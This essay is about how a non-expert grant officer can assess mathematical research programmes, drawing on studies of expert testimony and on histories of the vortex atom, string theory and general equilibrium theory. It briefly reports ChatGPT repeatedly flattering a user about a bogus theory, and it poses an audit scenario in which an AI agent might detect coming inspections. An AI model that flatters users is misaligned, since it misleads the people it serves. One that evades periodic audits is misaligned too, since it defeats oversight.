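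Let H be the hypothesis that the applicants' central definition describes real neural networks. Suppose the officer initially gives H a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. She then learns that X, a respected theorist outside the team, believes H. To update, she multiplies her odds by the likelihood ratio:

P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

If an expert X has a 0.6 probability of believing H when H is true and 0.3 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 2. An outsider who gave H a 10% chance and then learns that X believes it should raise her estimate to about 18%, because her odds double from 1:9 to 2:9.

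Now a second theorist, Y, agrees with X. The officer should multiply her odds again, by

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

If Y judged the matter independently and is as reliable as X, the ratio is also 0.6/0.3 = 2. Ten such people would multiply her odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The odds would then be 2,048 to 9, so she should be more than 99% confident.

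But suppose that Y believes whatever X believes. Both probabilities are then 1, so their ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, or 40%, provided the figure is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Now suppose that ten followers are very slightly discriminating, and each would agree with X with probability 0.96 when H is true and 0.95 when it is false. Together they multiply the odds by only about 1.11, which raises the officer's confidence from 18% to 20%.

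Real experts fall somewhere between these cases, because they attend the same workshops and read the same papers. The officer can get some idea of where by asking each expert how they reached their view. Goldman points out that people who have heard X's argument can still provide new evidence if they looked for objections that X had not considered. So a referee who can name a serious objection and explain why it fails provides better evidence than several who say that X is brilliant.

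She also needs to know whom the applicants did not mention, because applicants who choose their own referees will tend to show her only the endorsements. Suppose ten independent theorists endorse H, but another ten considered it and declined to. Each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.7, and together they cancel nearly all the support. From the same 18%, she should end up at about 46%.

Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason for doubt is that followers may have chosen their leader carefully. If ten able mathematicians each compared several theorists before deciding to trust X, their choice is evidence that X is reliable, even if they now accept everything X says. This helps only if the officer can find out how they chose.

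### Fluency without the mathematics

Someone who advises the officer need not be able to do the research. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, describe several levels of expertise. The lowest is "beer-mat knowledge", a sentence or two that a brewery might print on a drinks mat. Popular understanding comes from magazines and general books, and primary source knowledge comes from technical papers. Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language and judgements without the ability to do its research, which comes from spending a long time talking with the researchers. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the research.

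Collins and Evans think that reading papers alone can badly mislead people, because the literature doesn't show which papers the experts take seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, the physicist who pioneered the search for gravitational waves, published a paper reporting new evidence that he had detected them. It looked like any other physics paper and its author was famous, but specialists had stopped believing his claims years earlier and ignored it. An outsider would have learned this quickly by talking to them.

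Collins had studied gravitational-wave physicists for about thirty years but could not do their calculations. To test his interactional expertise, he and his colleagues adapted Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by reading their answers. A specialist wrote seven questions about gravitational-wave physics, and Collins and a physicist from the field answered them. The researchers sent both sets of answers to nine other specialists and asked which came from the physicist. Seven could not tell, and the other two chose Collins.

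In related experiments, colour-blind people, who had heard others talk about colour all their lives, passed as people with normal colour vision. People without perfect pitch, who had not spent their lives among those who have it, could not pass as having it. This supports the idea that immersion matters, but the gravitational-wave test involved only one sociologist, who was unusually experienced, and its questions required no calculation.

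The result helps the officer if she can find someone like Collins, such as a science journalist or former grant manager who has spent years among alignment theorists. That person could tell her which results the theorists rely on and which they have quietly dropped. However, the test measured whether Collins could talk like a physicist, not whether he could predict which projects would succeed. The result also gives her reason to be cautious when interviewing applicants, because someone can discuss a theory fluently without being able to develop it.

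### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

Goldman prefers to judge experts by their track records, which requires results that a novice can check. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen calls a field "obvious" if it produces such results and "subtle" if it does not. Aeronautical engineering is obvious because anyone can see that aeroplanes rarely crash. One of his candidates for a subtle field is number theory, where he says he can't tell a good proof from "mechanically generated garbage".

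A subtle field may still be linked to an obvious one. Outsiders can't check particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that their reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field without any such link a cognitive island, where people need expertise to recognise expertise. His main candidates are morality and aesthetics.

Most of Goldman's sources don't help a complete novice on an island. The novice has no track records to check. Agreement and appraisals are useful only after the novice has worked out whose opinions count, which is the original problem. The novice can watch a debate, but can't tell whether a confident reply is a good one. Evidence about interests is the most useful, because the novice can find out who pays someone or whose student they were without knowing any mathematics. It can give the officer a reason to distrust one adviser, but can't show that another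 is competent.

Mathematical alignment research is only partly isolated from other fields. Its proofs are connected to the rest of mathematics, and its definitions are connected to machine learning when theorists make predictions that experimenters can test. But nobody has yet used one of these theories to help build a safe, very capable AI system, so outsiders have no working system to show that the theories are useful.

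Nguyen argues that expert advice can still be useful on an island, because people with some knowledge can recognise those who have more. For example, he might notice that an adviser keeps raising arguments he had not thought of and, on reflection, finds better than his own. A mathematician with a few months to read about alignment could assess the applicants this way. But people with mistaken views may choose advisers who share them and become more confident as a result, which Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber. He stresses that this can happen to people who are trying hard to get things right. A foundation could create such an echo chamber by hiring one adviser with poor judgement and letting that person recommend all the others.

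### When difficulty looks like depth

Outsiders may also be too impressed by mathematics they can't follow. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested this with 200 American adults, recruited online, who had postgraduate degrees and experience of reading research. They read two genuine abstracts, one about food sharing among islanders and one about how a criminal record affects job applications, and rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100. Eriksson had added a sentence to one of the abstracts, chosen at random, containing an equation that meant nothing there because he had taken it from an unrelated paper on reaction times.

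| Field of degree | Participants | Average rating advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science or technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 |
| Humanities or social science | 84 | 6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 |
| All participants | 200 | 4.7 |

The advantage was statistically significant in the humanities and social science group, in the "other" group and overall. It was at least as large among people who had read over 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

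The experiment's average difference of 4.7 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 21 in individual differences. Participants reported their own degrees and judged only abstracts, and Eriksson did not test whether mathematical training protected the scientists. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Eriksson does cite some related evidence from an earlier study, in which irrelevant neuroscience made psychological explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscientists.

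Sperber argues in *The Guru Effect* that obscure writers gain admirers because readers who trust an author assume that a baffling passage must have a point, and often "judge profound what they have failed to grasp". When many people do this, each one's admiration gives the others another reason to trust the author, and the reputation can grow far beyond what anyone has understood. These admirers are close to Goldman's followers, so a hundred of them might give the officer little more evidence than one would.

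Specialists can also be misled by mathematics that doesn't fit its subject. In 2005 the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish when their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by more than 2.9013 to 1. The figure came from equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz had used to model convection in a fluid. Nicholas Brown, a part-time master's student, became suspicious and enlisted the physicist Alan Sokal. Their critique with Harris Friedman, *The complex dynamics of wishful thinking* (2013), attacked the use of these equations to describe emotions, and the journal later published a correction withdrawing the model. Lorenz's equations are sound, and the fault lay in applying them to emotions. According to the critique, anyone who applies such equations should justify them with theory, evidence or both. The officer can ask her applicants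 for the same justification without solving an equation.

Length alone can also impress experts. In an experiment in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), researchers lengthened reviews of scientific papers without adding anything useful. The longer versions scored 4.29 on average, compared with 3.73 for the originals, and senior reviewers were influenced about as much as the others. Obscure writing is not necessarily a sign of dishonesty, however. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) found that fraudulent papers were more obscure than genuine ones on average, but 86% of the difference was associated with their using fewer adjectives, which is not a good reason to reject a grant application.

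Chatbots have made it easy to write pages of plausible mathematics, which until recently took years of training. In August 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, had spent some 300 hours over three weeks talking to ChatGPT. A question about pi led to a supposed new theory called "chronoarithmics", which ChatGPT said could break widely used encryption. Brooks asked for a reality check more than fifty times, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He gave up the theory after Google's Gemini told him there was almost no chance that it was real.

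Alignment forums have had to deal with similar work. LessWrong introduced a policy on AI-written posts in March 2025. That September, a contributor published a guide there, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, which advises people to ask a different AI model for criticism without revealing that the idea is theirs. A study of about two million preprints, published in *Science* in December 2025 by Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues, suggests that the old signals of quality have weakened widely. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication in papers written without AI, but with a worse chance in papers that showed signs of AI use.

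AI can make mathematical polish much weaker evidence that a proposal is sound. Suppose that 90% of sound proposals look polished, and that 15% of empty ones used to. Polish then multiplied the odds that a proposal was sound by 6. If AI raises the second figure to 85%, polish multiplies those odds by only about 1.06. AI systems now prove important theorems, so AI authorship is not a sign that a proposal is empty. Theorists can have a computer check a formal proof, but this establishes only that the proof is correct.

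### Dismissing sound work

An officer who ignored anything strange, or anything from people without university posts, would miss much of the theory in alignment research, because it comes from small non-profits and independent researchers.

Status affects how people judge quality. *Status drives how we cite* (2020) reports an experiment in which researchers rated less-cited papers lower when they were shown the citation counts. Seeing the counts made no substantial difference to ratings of papers in the most-cited half. It also had no statistically significant effect on judgements of validity, which gives the officer a small reason to ask referees specific questions about correctness as well as for an overall opinion.

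A more famous experiment is harder to interpret. In 1982 Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported taking twelve published psychology articles by researchers at prestigious American departments, replacing the names and institutions with invented ones, and sending the articles back to the journals that had published them. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. Because the journals rejected about 80% of all submissions anyway, the result may mainly show that reviewers disagree a great deal about the same work, rather than that they are prejudiced against unknown institutions. If so, a single hostile report should not be enough to reject an unfamiliar proposal.

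Mathematics can put readers off as well as impress them. Tim Fawcett and Andrew Higginson found in 2012 that papers in ecology and evolution received 28% fewer citations for each additional equation per page of main text. This is compatible with Eriksson's result. His participants could admire one equation at the end of an abstract without working through it, but a biologist has to understand a paper full of equations to use it. A theory may therefore be neglected because few people have made the effort to understand it.

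Even so, most theories that strangers send to experts are wrong, and AI lets people produce many more of them. Busy reviewers may respond by relying more on credentials, which would make it harder for a capable outsider to get a hearing. The officer could instead set every applicant the same small task, such as applying their theory to the company that audits its AI agent one day in five. They would work at a whiteboard while a mathematician asks questions, and would have to explain what they assume about the agent and what happens if it can tell when an inspection is coming. An independent researcher would have the same chance as a professor to answer well, and the officer could follow much of the conversation herself.

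## Physics: the vortex atom and string theory

Physicists have twice worked for decades on an ambitious mathematical theory of matter that no experiment confirmed. Lord Kelvin proposed the first, the vortex atom, in 1867. Physicists had abandoned it by about 1900, so anyone can compare its supporters' hopes with what happened. Physicists are still working on the second, string theory, and its critics and defenders have been making their cases to the general public since at least 2006.

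### Atoms as rings in a fluid

In 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proved that nothing can create or destroy a vortex in a perfect, or frictionless, fluid. The vortex either closes on itself in a ring or ends at the edge of the fluid. In 1867, as Kragh recounts in *The Vortex Atom* (2002), the physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed Kelvin an apparatus that puffed out smoke rings. Kelvin saw in them a model of the atom, which could be a vortex ring in a perfect fluid filling all space. Many physicists took this fluid to be the ether, the medium they believed carried light.

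On this theory, atoms would be permanent because vortex rings were, and the elements would differ because rings can link and knot in different ways. Rings also vibrate, which might explain why each element gives off light of particular colours. Kelvin suggested that a sodium atom was two linked rings, because sodium's yellow light consists of two almost identical colours. James Clerk Maxwell, the leading theorist of the day, admired the theory because the laws of fluid motion fixed everything else about a vortex once it was moving, so its supporters could not add a new force whenever they needed one. He called the mathematical difficulties "enormous" but added that "the glory of surmounting them would be unique".

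More than a dozen British mathematicians and physicists worked on the vortex atom theory. By 1879, according to *Vortices and atoms in the Maxwellian era*, they and Helmholtz had established the basic laws of vortices in a perfect fluid. They then studied hollow, spherical and spiral vortices, and published mostly in mathematical journals. J. J. Thomson, who later discovered the electron, won a Cambridge prize for an 1882 essay that applied the theory to chemistry. He calculated that up to six vortices could form a stable ring. This fitted the chemical evidence, since chemists knew of no gas in which one atom held more than six others. But he also had to assume that nitrogen and phosphorus could form only one bond, which chemists already knew was wrong.

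Other comparisons with measurements went worse. Tait wrote in 1876 that physicists should reject the theory at once if someone showed that it could not explain gravity. No one showed this, but the theory never produced a convincing explanation of gravity either. Maxwell pointed out that vortex atoms could vibrate in endlessly many ways, so a gas made of them would absorb heat without limit. In Thomson's version, atoms slowed down as a gas got hotter. Osborne Reynolds objected that sound cannot travel faster than the atoms that carry it, so it should then travel more slowly in hot gas, but it actually travels faster. Thomson had suggested an experiment that might have decided between his theory of gases and the standard one, but apparently no one carried it out.

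Supporters could meet most objections by choosing another kind of vortex. In 1896 George FitzGerald calculated that if atoms were thin rings, a mercury atom should take up about 2,800 times as much space as a hydrogen atom, which contradicted the evidence. He concluded that people should study thick rings, spheres and worm-shaped vortices instead. Kragh thinks the theory "explained too much – and therefore too little". He observes that it could have accommodated any atomic weight for chlorine as easily as the real one.

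### What an outsider could have seen in the 1880s

Someone who knew no mathematics could have noticed that supporters called the theory beautiful, ingenious and promising, but rarely correct. Oliver Lodge wrote in 1883 that one might almost say it "deserves to be true". Supporters also relied on mathematics that did not exist yet. Tait thought that a full analysis of two colliding rings might occupy Europe's best mathematicians for two or three generations. In 1895, when the theory was 28 years old, William Hicks argued that nobody could test it until the mathematics had improved.

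Nearly all the supporters were British, and many had trained at Cambridge, so their opinions were far from independent. Helmholtz, whose theorem had inspired the theory, lectured on atoms in London in 1881 and did not mention vortex atoms. His silence is only weak evidence against the theory, since physicists on the Continent generally preferred theories without a fluid. But an outsider who asked a few of those physicists for an opinion would have heard a view that the Cambridge mathematicians were not expressing.

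Kelvin said in 1881 that the theory was "a dream" until it could explain gravity, electricity, magnetism and chemical bonding. His best argument for it at the time was that "no other theory of matter is possible". He gave it up around 1887, after failing for years to prove that the rings were stable, and Thomson had done the same by 1890. No experiment had refuted the theory. Kragh calls its end "abandonment by exhaustion" and says that, in Lakatos's terms, the programme began to degenerate soon after it started.

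The mathematics remained useful after the physical theory failed. Tait wanted to know how many different knots were available to serve as elements, so he began to classify them, and his tables became the foundation of knot theory. By the mid-1880s he was publishing on knots without mentioning atoms. Thomson reused his calculations about rings of vortices when he worked out how electrons might be arranged in an atom. A patron who funded this work in 1870 would have received a new branch of mathematics and some help with later models of electrons in the atom, but no theory of matter.

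### What string theory is meant to explain

Einstein's general theory of relativity describes gravity, and quantum theory describes the other known forces. Physicists cannot simply combine them, because the usual quantum methods give infinite answers when applied to gravity at very short distances. String theorists hope to avoid the infinities by replacing point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings. Each way of vibrating would look like a different particle. One of these vibrations has the properties of the graviton, the particle that should carry gravity, so a single theory might cover every force.

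Physicists invented string theory around 1970 to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, but the theory predicted a massless particle that did not fit that force. They soon found a better theory of the force. In 1974 Joël Scherk and John Schwarz proposed that the unwanted particle was the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity.

For the next ten years few people worked on the idea, partly because theories of this type seemed to contain anomalies. An anomaly is a conflict between quantum mechanics and a symmetry that a theory depends on, and it can lead to nonsense such as probabilities that do not add up to 1. In 1984 Michael Green and Schwarz calculated the anomalies for a string theory with ten dimensions of space and time, and found that they can cancel, but only if the theory has exactly 496 of the particles that carry forces other than gravity. The symmetry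 group SO(32) provides 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 of them, and another, E8 × E8, provides 248 + 248 = 496.

Physicists wrote more than a thousand papers on string theory in the following two years. Their excitement was understandable, because the theory could easily have failed this test and nobody had designed it to pass. But the calculation only removed a reason to think the theory was impossible, and many consistent theories are false.

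### Why nobody has tested it

The world appears to have four dimensions, three of space and one of time. String theorists suppose that the theory's other six dimensions are curled up too small to see, often in shapes called Calabi–Yau manifolds. In most versions of the theory, strings would show up only at energies near 10¹⁹ GeV. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reaches about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV with a ring 27 kilometres in circumference. To reach 10¹⁹ GeV with the same magnets, physicists would need a ring about 2,000 light years in circumference.

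Physicists could still test the theory indirectly if it implied something definite about particles at lower energies. In the 1980s many hoped that it would have only one solution, from which they could calculate the mass of the electron and everything else. Instead they found an enormous number of solutions, often put at 10⁵⁰⁰, which they call the landscape. Alonso-Serrano and Jannes (2019), in *Conceptual challenges on the road to the multiverse*, explain that each solution could describe a universe with its own particles, its own constants and even its own number of dimensions. Some theorists believe that most of the apparent solutions are inconsistent and belong to the "swampland". If they are right, very few may remain, but nobody has yet identified the one that describes our universe. String theorists therefore have much the same problem as FitzGerald, whose fluid could move in so many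 ways that it could have fitted almost any observation.

String theorists also hoped for support from evidence of supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry that gives every known particle a heavier partner. Most versions of string theory need supersymmetry at some energy, and many physicists had separate reasons for expecting the partners to appear at the LHC. The collider found the Higgs boson in 2012 but no partners. In the simplest models, its searches have ruled out masses below 2,000 GeV for the gluon's partner. In 2016 a group of physicists conceded a bet, signed in Copenhagen, that partners would be found by then.

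Defenders correctly point out that string theory does not predict the energy at which the partners should appear, so their absence does not refute it. But many string theorists had said that finding them would be encouraging. If finding them would have supported the theory, not finding them has to count against it, though perhaps only slightly. Suppose an outsider thought there was a 50% chance of finding partners if string theory was true and a 30% chance if it was false. Not finding them would then multiply the odds on string theory by 0.5/0.7, so someone who started at 50% would drop to about 42%.

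### The critics and the defenders

Two books brought the dispute to a wide audience in 2006. Lee Smolin argued in *The Trouble with Physics* that string theorists had come to dominate hiring and funding in fundamental physics, especially in the United States, and that young physicists with other ideas could not get jobs. Peter Woit argued in *Not Even Wrong* that string theory was too poorly defined to predict anything, and so could not even be false. Both Smolin, who has worked on a rival theory called loop quantum gravity, and the string theorists who answered him had an interest in the outcome.

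In 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk wrote in *Nature* that some physicists wanted to exempt elegant theories from testing, and that this would damage the public's trust in science. They suggested asking the theorists what evidence would persuade them to give up their theories. Alonso-Serrano and Jannes take a milder position on the related idea of a multiverse, a collection of universes like those the landscape might describe. They think the idea would be much stronger if it led to concrete predictions about our own universe. They describe some attempts at this, such as looking for traces of collisions with other universes in the radiation left over from the Big Bang.

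Defenders reply that someone has to work on quantum gravity and that string theory has solved problems nobody built it to solve. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used it to count the internal states of certain black holes. Their result agreed with a formula that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had found by different reasoning in the 1970s. The agreement is impressive, but the calculation covered a special kind of black hole that astronomers have never seen, and nobody has tested the formula itself by experiment.

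Kragh (2002) noticed that string theorists sounded a lot like Victorian vortex theorists. In a 1998 interview, the string theorist Edward Witten said that the theory's final form might "drop out of the sky" any day, but that more probably younger physicists would have to judge it well into the next century. Kragh comments that Hicks and FitzGerald felt roughly the same way about the vortex theory a century earlier. The resemblance should make people cautious, but it cannot show whether string theory will succeed, because supporters of successful theories also sounded hopeful in the early days.

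### Dawid's three arguments

The philosopher Richard Dawid, who trained as a physicist, thinks string theorists have three good reasons for their confidence even without tests. First, physicists have looked hard for an alternative and not found one. Second, the theory has turned out to explain things it was not meant to, such as the entropy of black holes. Third, earlier theories from the same research tradition, which physicists also trusted before they could test them, later passed their tests. Hartmann (2016), in *Assessing Scientific Theories*, gives similar reasons and adds that string theory resolves the conflict between quantum theory and relativity.

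Dawid's favourite precedent is the Higgs boson. From the 1980s, particle physicists were confident that something like the Higgs mechanism gave particles their mass, because they could find no other way to explain the data. They were proved right in 2012, but they had been confident only of the general mechanism and had little faith in any one version of it.

In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014) used probability theory to work out when a failed search for rivals to a theory supports it. Nobody knows how many rivals could explain the same data. The more there are, the less likely it is that scientists happened to pick the right theory, and the more likely that someone would have found another by now. If nobody has, there are probably fewer rivals than people thought, and the theory is more likely to be right. The proof also assumes that the difficulty of the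 problem is independent of the number of rivals, and that once this number is known, the failed search provides no further evidence about whether the theory is right.

A simple case shows how much the argument is worth. Suppose there are equally likely to be one or nine rivals, and that scientists had no better than a random chance of picking the right theory. H then has a 1 in 2 chance of being right if there is one rival and a 1 in 10 chance if there are nine, or 30% overall. If nobody finds a rival, the probability that H is right rises by

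0.5 × 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.1) × (f₁ − f₉) / P(nobody finds a rival),

where f₁ and f₉ are the chances that nobody finds a rival when one or nine exist. If f₁ and f₉ are nearly equal, the argument is worth almost nothing.

| How hard it is to find a rival | f₁ | f₉ | Probability that H is right after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly easy | 80% | 20% | 42% |
| Very hard | 98% | 95% | 30.3% |
| Equally likely to be either | 89% | 57.5% | 34% |

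Someone with the beliefs in the last row learns more about the difficulty of the problem than about H. The failed search raises their belief that rivals are very hard to find from 50% to 66%, but their belief in H only from 30% to 34%. Dawid and colleagues accept that this can happen and that it weakens the argument. In their model, difficulty covers everything that affects the search except the number of rivals, including the scientists' ability and resources. If Smolin is right that physicists with other ideas could not get jobs, too few people have looked for rivals for their failure to be strong evidence.

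What people count as a rival also matters. Smolin would say that loop quantum gravity is one. String theorists usually answer that it does not unify gravity with the other forces and has not been shown to reproduce Einstein's theory at large distances. An outsider can't settle this, but can ask whether string theorists chose these requirements before or after seeing which theories met them.

The philosopher Philippe van Basshuysen rejects the whole approach in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*. He argues that the proof begs the question because it can convince only people who already accept that a theory can gain support without empirical evidence. Dawid and colleagues say that the proof works for anyone who allows even a tiny chance that the number of rival theories is finite. This requirement is very weak, but it guarantees only some increase in confidence in the theory,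 which could be a tiny fraction of 1%. In *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021), Dawid argues that the increase can be substantial under assumptions that are plausible in a successful field.

The argument therefore relies heavily on the track record of similar theories, and that record depends on which theories count as similar. Particle physicists correctly predicted the W and Z bosons, the top quark and the Higgs boson. But in the 1970s they proposed a simple theory uniting three of the forces, which implied that protons decay at a rate that experiments soon ruled out. Many also expected to find supersymmetry at the LHC, where no evidence for it has appeared. Kelvin belonged to perhaps the most successful tradition in the physics of his time, and sixteen years before Thomson discovered the electron, he said that no theory of matter other than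 the vortex atom was possible.

Dawid and colleagues concede that nobody can measure the strength of a no-alternatives argument in philosophy, because philosophical theories have no record of empirical testing. Alignment theorists are in much the same position. If four of them tell the programme officer that theirs is the only approach that could work, she should ask how many people have looked for alternatives.

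### The number 317,206,375

String theorists' best-known success that outsiders could check was in geometry. It concerned the quintic threefold, a shape made up of the solutions to an equation of degree five. This shape has six ordinary dimensions and is a Calabi–Yau manifold, so it interested string theorists as a possible shape for the hidden dimensions. Mathematicians wanted to know how many curves of each degree it contains. A curve of degree 1 is a straight line, and one of degree 2 is a conic, such as an ellipse. Mathematicians had known since the nineteenth century that a typical quintic threefold contains 2,875 lines, and in the 1980s Sheldon Katz found that it contains 609,250 conics. Curves of degree 3 were much harder to count.

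String theorists had noticed that two Calabi–Yau manifolds of different shapes could lead to exactly the same physics, a relationship they called mirror symmetry. This meant that they could swap a hard calculation on one shape for an easier one on its mirror. In 1991 Philip Candelas and three colleagues did this for the quintic. They calculated a physical quantity on the mirror as a series in a variable q, and proposed that its coefficients contained the numbers of curves n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on:

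5 + 2,875q + 4,876,875q² + 8,564,575,000q³ + …
= 5 + n₁q + (8n₂ + n₁)q² + (27n₃ + n₁)q³ + …

Anyone can do the remaining arithmetic. The number of lines, n₁, is 2,875. Subtracting this from the next coefficient and dividing by 8 gives 609,250, Katz's number. Subtracting 2,875 from the coefficient after that and dividing by 27 gives 317,206,375 curves of degree 3.

Two Norwegian mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had meanwhile calculated the same number by computer with established methods and got 2,682,549,425. An outsider who followed the usual rule of trusting the more rigorous method would have sided with them. The mathematician David Morrison, who wrote a guide to the physicists' work for his colleagues that July, reports that the physicists had only a rough derivation of their formula, based on some assumptions. The version he put online the following February,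 *Mirror Symmetry and Rational Curves on Quintic Threefolds* (Morrison, 1992), has the words "Not any more!!" after a sentence about "difficulties" with n₃. Ellingsrud and Strømme had found a mistake in their computer program, and correcting it gave the physicists' answer, 317,206,375.

The physicists did have one piece of evidence before then that a layperson could have appreciated. A count of curves has to be a whole number, but nothing obvious guarantees that dividing by 8, 27, 64 and so on will give one. Morrison says the physicists had worked out at least ten coefficients and that every division gave a whole number. If the coefficients had been random whole numbers, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 5 × 10¹⁹. The physicists found this result more convincing than the match with the two known numbers.

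Later work confirmed the physicists' method. Maxim Kontsevich calculated the number of degree 4 curves in a different way and got the same answer, 242,467,530,000. Ellingsrud and Strømme (1994), in *Bott's Formula and Enumerative Geometry*, counted curves on other shapes and again found the numbers that mirror symmetry predicted. Other mathematicians proved the physicists' formula for the quintic a few years later. Katz and Morrison (2022), in *Enumerative geometry of the mirror quintic*, write that mirror symmetry "burst upon the mathematical scene" with the 1991 calculation, and mathematicians have been extending the technique since.

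This is about as good as evidence from outside a programme can be. The physicists published a specific number, experts with no reason to favour them disagreed, and those experts then found their own mistake. This strongly suggests that string theorists' methods lead to correct mathematics even where they cannot yet prove the results. The theory is also less likely to be hopelessly inconsistent, because such a theory would probably not have produced so many exact divisions.

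This geometric result is very little evidence that the universe is made of strings. The quintic threefold would contain 317,206,375 curves of degree 3 whatever matter was made of, just as Tait's tables of knots are correct although atoms are not knots. The vortex theory also led to new mathematics and was false, which weakens the argument that a theory this productive is more likely to be true. In 1991, funders who wanted new geometry had an excellent reason to support string theorists, but they had learned hardly anything about what the world is made of.

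### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

No experiment has detected a string or a supersymmetric partner, but string theorists have begun to give more specific answers to Ellis and Silk's question. In 2025 Jonathan Heckman and colleagues argued that string theory would be in serious trouble if the LHC found a family of five related particles that interact through the weak nuclear force, because no known version of the theory can produce such a family on its own. The risk to the theory is real but small, because hardly anyone expects to find such a family. For the same reason, not finding one would give the theory almost no support.

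Astronomers may have provided a better test. In 2018 Vafa and colleagues conjectured that string theory does not allow the energy of empty space to stay constant and positive forever. At the time, most cosmologists thought that dark energy, which makes the universe expand ever faster, was such a constant. In March 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona reported signs that dark energy is getting weaker. The evidence ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data they included, and physicists normally require 5 before they claim a discovery.

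Vafa's conjecture came before the observations, so it could count as a novel prediction. But it has not been proved, and other string theorists believe that the theory allows a constant dark energy, or something very close to it. If further observations show that dark energy is constant, most string theorists will probably give up the conjecture and keep string theory. In Lakatos's terms, the conjecture belongs to the protective belt. Many theories without strings also allow dark energy to weaken, so even confirmation that it is weakening would support string theory only modestly.

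In 2025 Clifford Cheung and colleagues derived string theory's formulas for scattering from a few assumptions about how particles scatter at very high energies, none of which involve strings. This strengthens Dawid's case, because it shows that string theory has few alternatives under those assumptions. Nobody knows whether the assumptions hold in nature, and testing them directly would take the same unreachable energies.

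Branahl would call some stalled physics programmes stagnant rather than degenerating, and quotes Dawid's remark that physicists may now wait longer than a whole career to learn whether a theory is right. CERN plans to shut down the LHC for an upgrade from mid-2026 until 2030, so new collisions there will not help for some years.

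## Economics: general equilibrium, macroeconomic models and auction design

Economists have relied on difficult mathematics for decades, with mixed results. In the 1950s theorists proved that all the markets in an economy can balance at once, and some of them later proved that very little about how the economy behaves follows from this result. Central banks use models descended from that theory, and economists still argue about them. Theorists who studied auctions and matching wrote rules that governments and hospitals adopted.

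### General equilibrium

In 1874 the French economist Léon Walras described an economy as a set of equations, one for each market. The price of coffee affects the demand for tea, so all the equations have to hold at the same time. Walras noted that there were as many equations as unknown prices, but this does not guarantee a solution. For example, the two equations x + y = 1 and x + y = 2 have two unknowns but no solution.

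Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu closed this gap in 1954. They proved that, under strict assumptions, an economy has at least one equilibrium, a set of prices at which nobody who is willing to pay goes without and nothing that has a price is left over. They assumed that nobody can influence prices, firms gain no advantage from being large, people prefer mixtures to extremes and always want more of something, and everyone starts with something to sell. Lionel McKenzie published a similar proof the same year.

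The theorem does not establish how many equilibria there are or whether an economy would ever reach one. In a simple example, a farmer owns 10 sacks of wheat, a weaver owns 10 rolls of cloth, and each wants wheat and cloth only in equal amounts. Cloth costs 1 a roll and wheat costs p a sack. The farmer's wealth is 10p, which buys 10p/(1 + p) of each good, and the weaver's wealth is 10, which buys 10/(1 + p) of each. Together they want 10(p + 1)/(1 + p) = 10 sacks and 10 rolls, which is what they own, so both markets balance at every price. If wheat costs 1, the farmer and the weaver each end up with 5 of each good, but if it costs 9, the farmer has 9 of each and the weaver has 1. An equilibrium exists, but the theory does not predict who will be rich.

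This village is a special case, but between 1972 and 1974 Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Debreu showed that the theory gives no reason to expect large economies with many kinds of people to behave better. They studied excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want minus the amount available. If everyone is rational, total excess demand changes smoothly with prices, stays the same if all prices double, and has a total value of zero across all goods. They proved that rationality guarantees almost nothing else. For any pattern with those properties, there is a set of rational consumers who would produce it, as long as no price is close to zero. People might buy more of a good when its price rises, or prices might cycle forever, as Herbert Scarf had already shown with an example in 1960.

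The result holds only if the theorist can assume whatever consumers the proof needs. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that an economist who also knows individual incomes could, in principle, find data that contradict the theory. Even so, the result was a serious blow to anyone who hoped to predict the behaviour of a whole economy from the rationality of its members. An outsider could have learned this without following the proofs, because one of the people reporting the result had made his reputation with earlier results in the theory's favour.

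### Weintraub's defence

Mark Blaug, a historian of economics, complained in 1980 that general equilibrium theory had no empirical content and that its practitioners were solving problems they had set themselves. The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg went further in 1983, arguing that economists had spent a century explaining behaviour by people's preferences and beliefs without getting much better at predicting it, and that economics was best regarded as a branch of applied mathematics.

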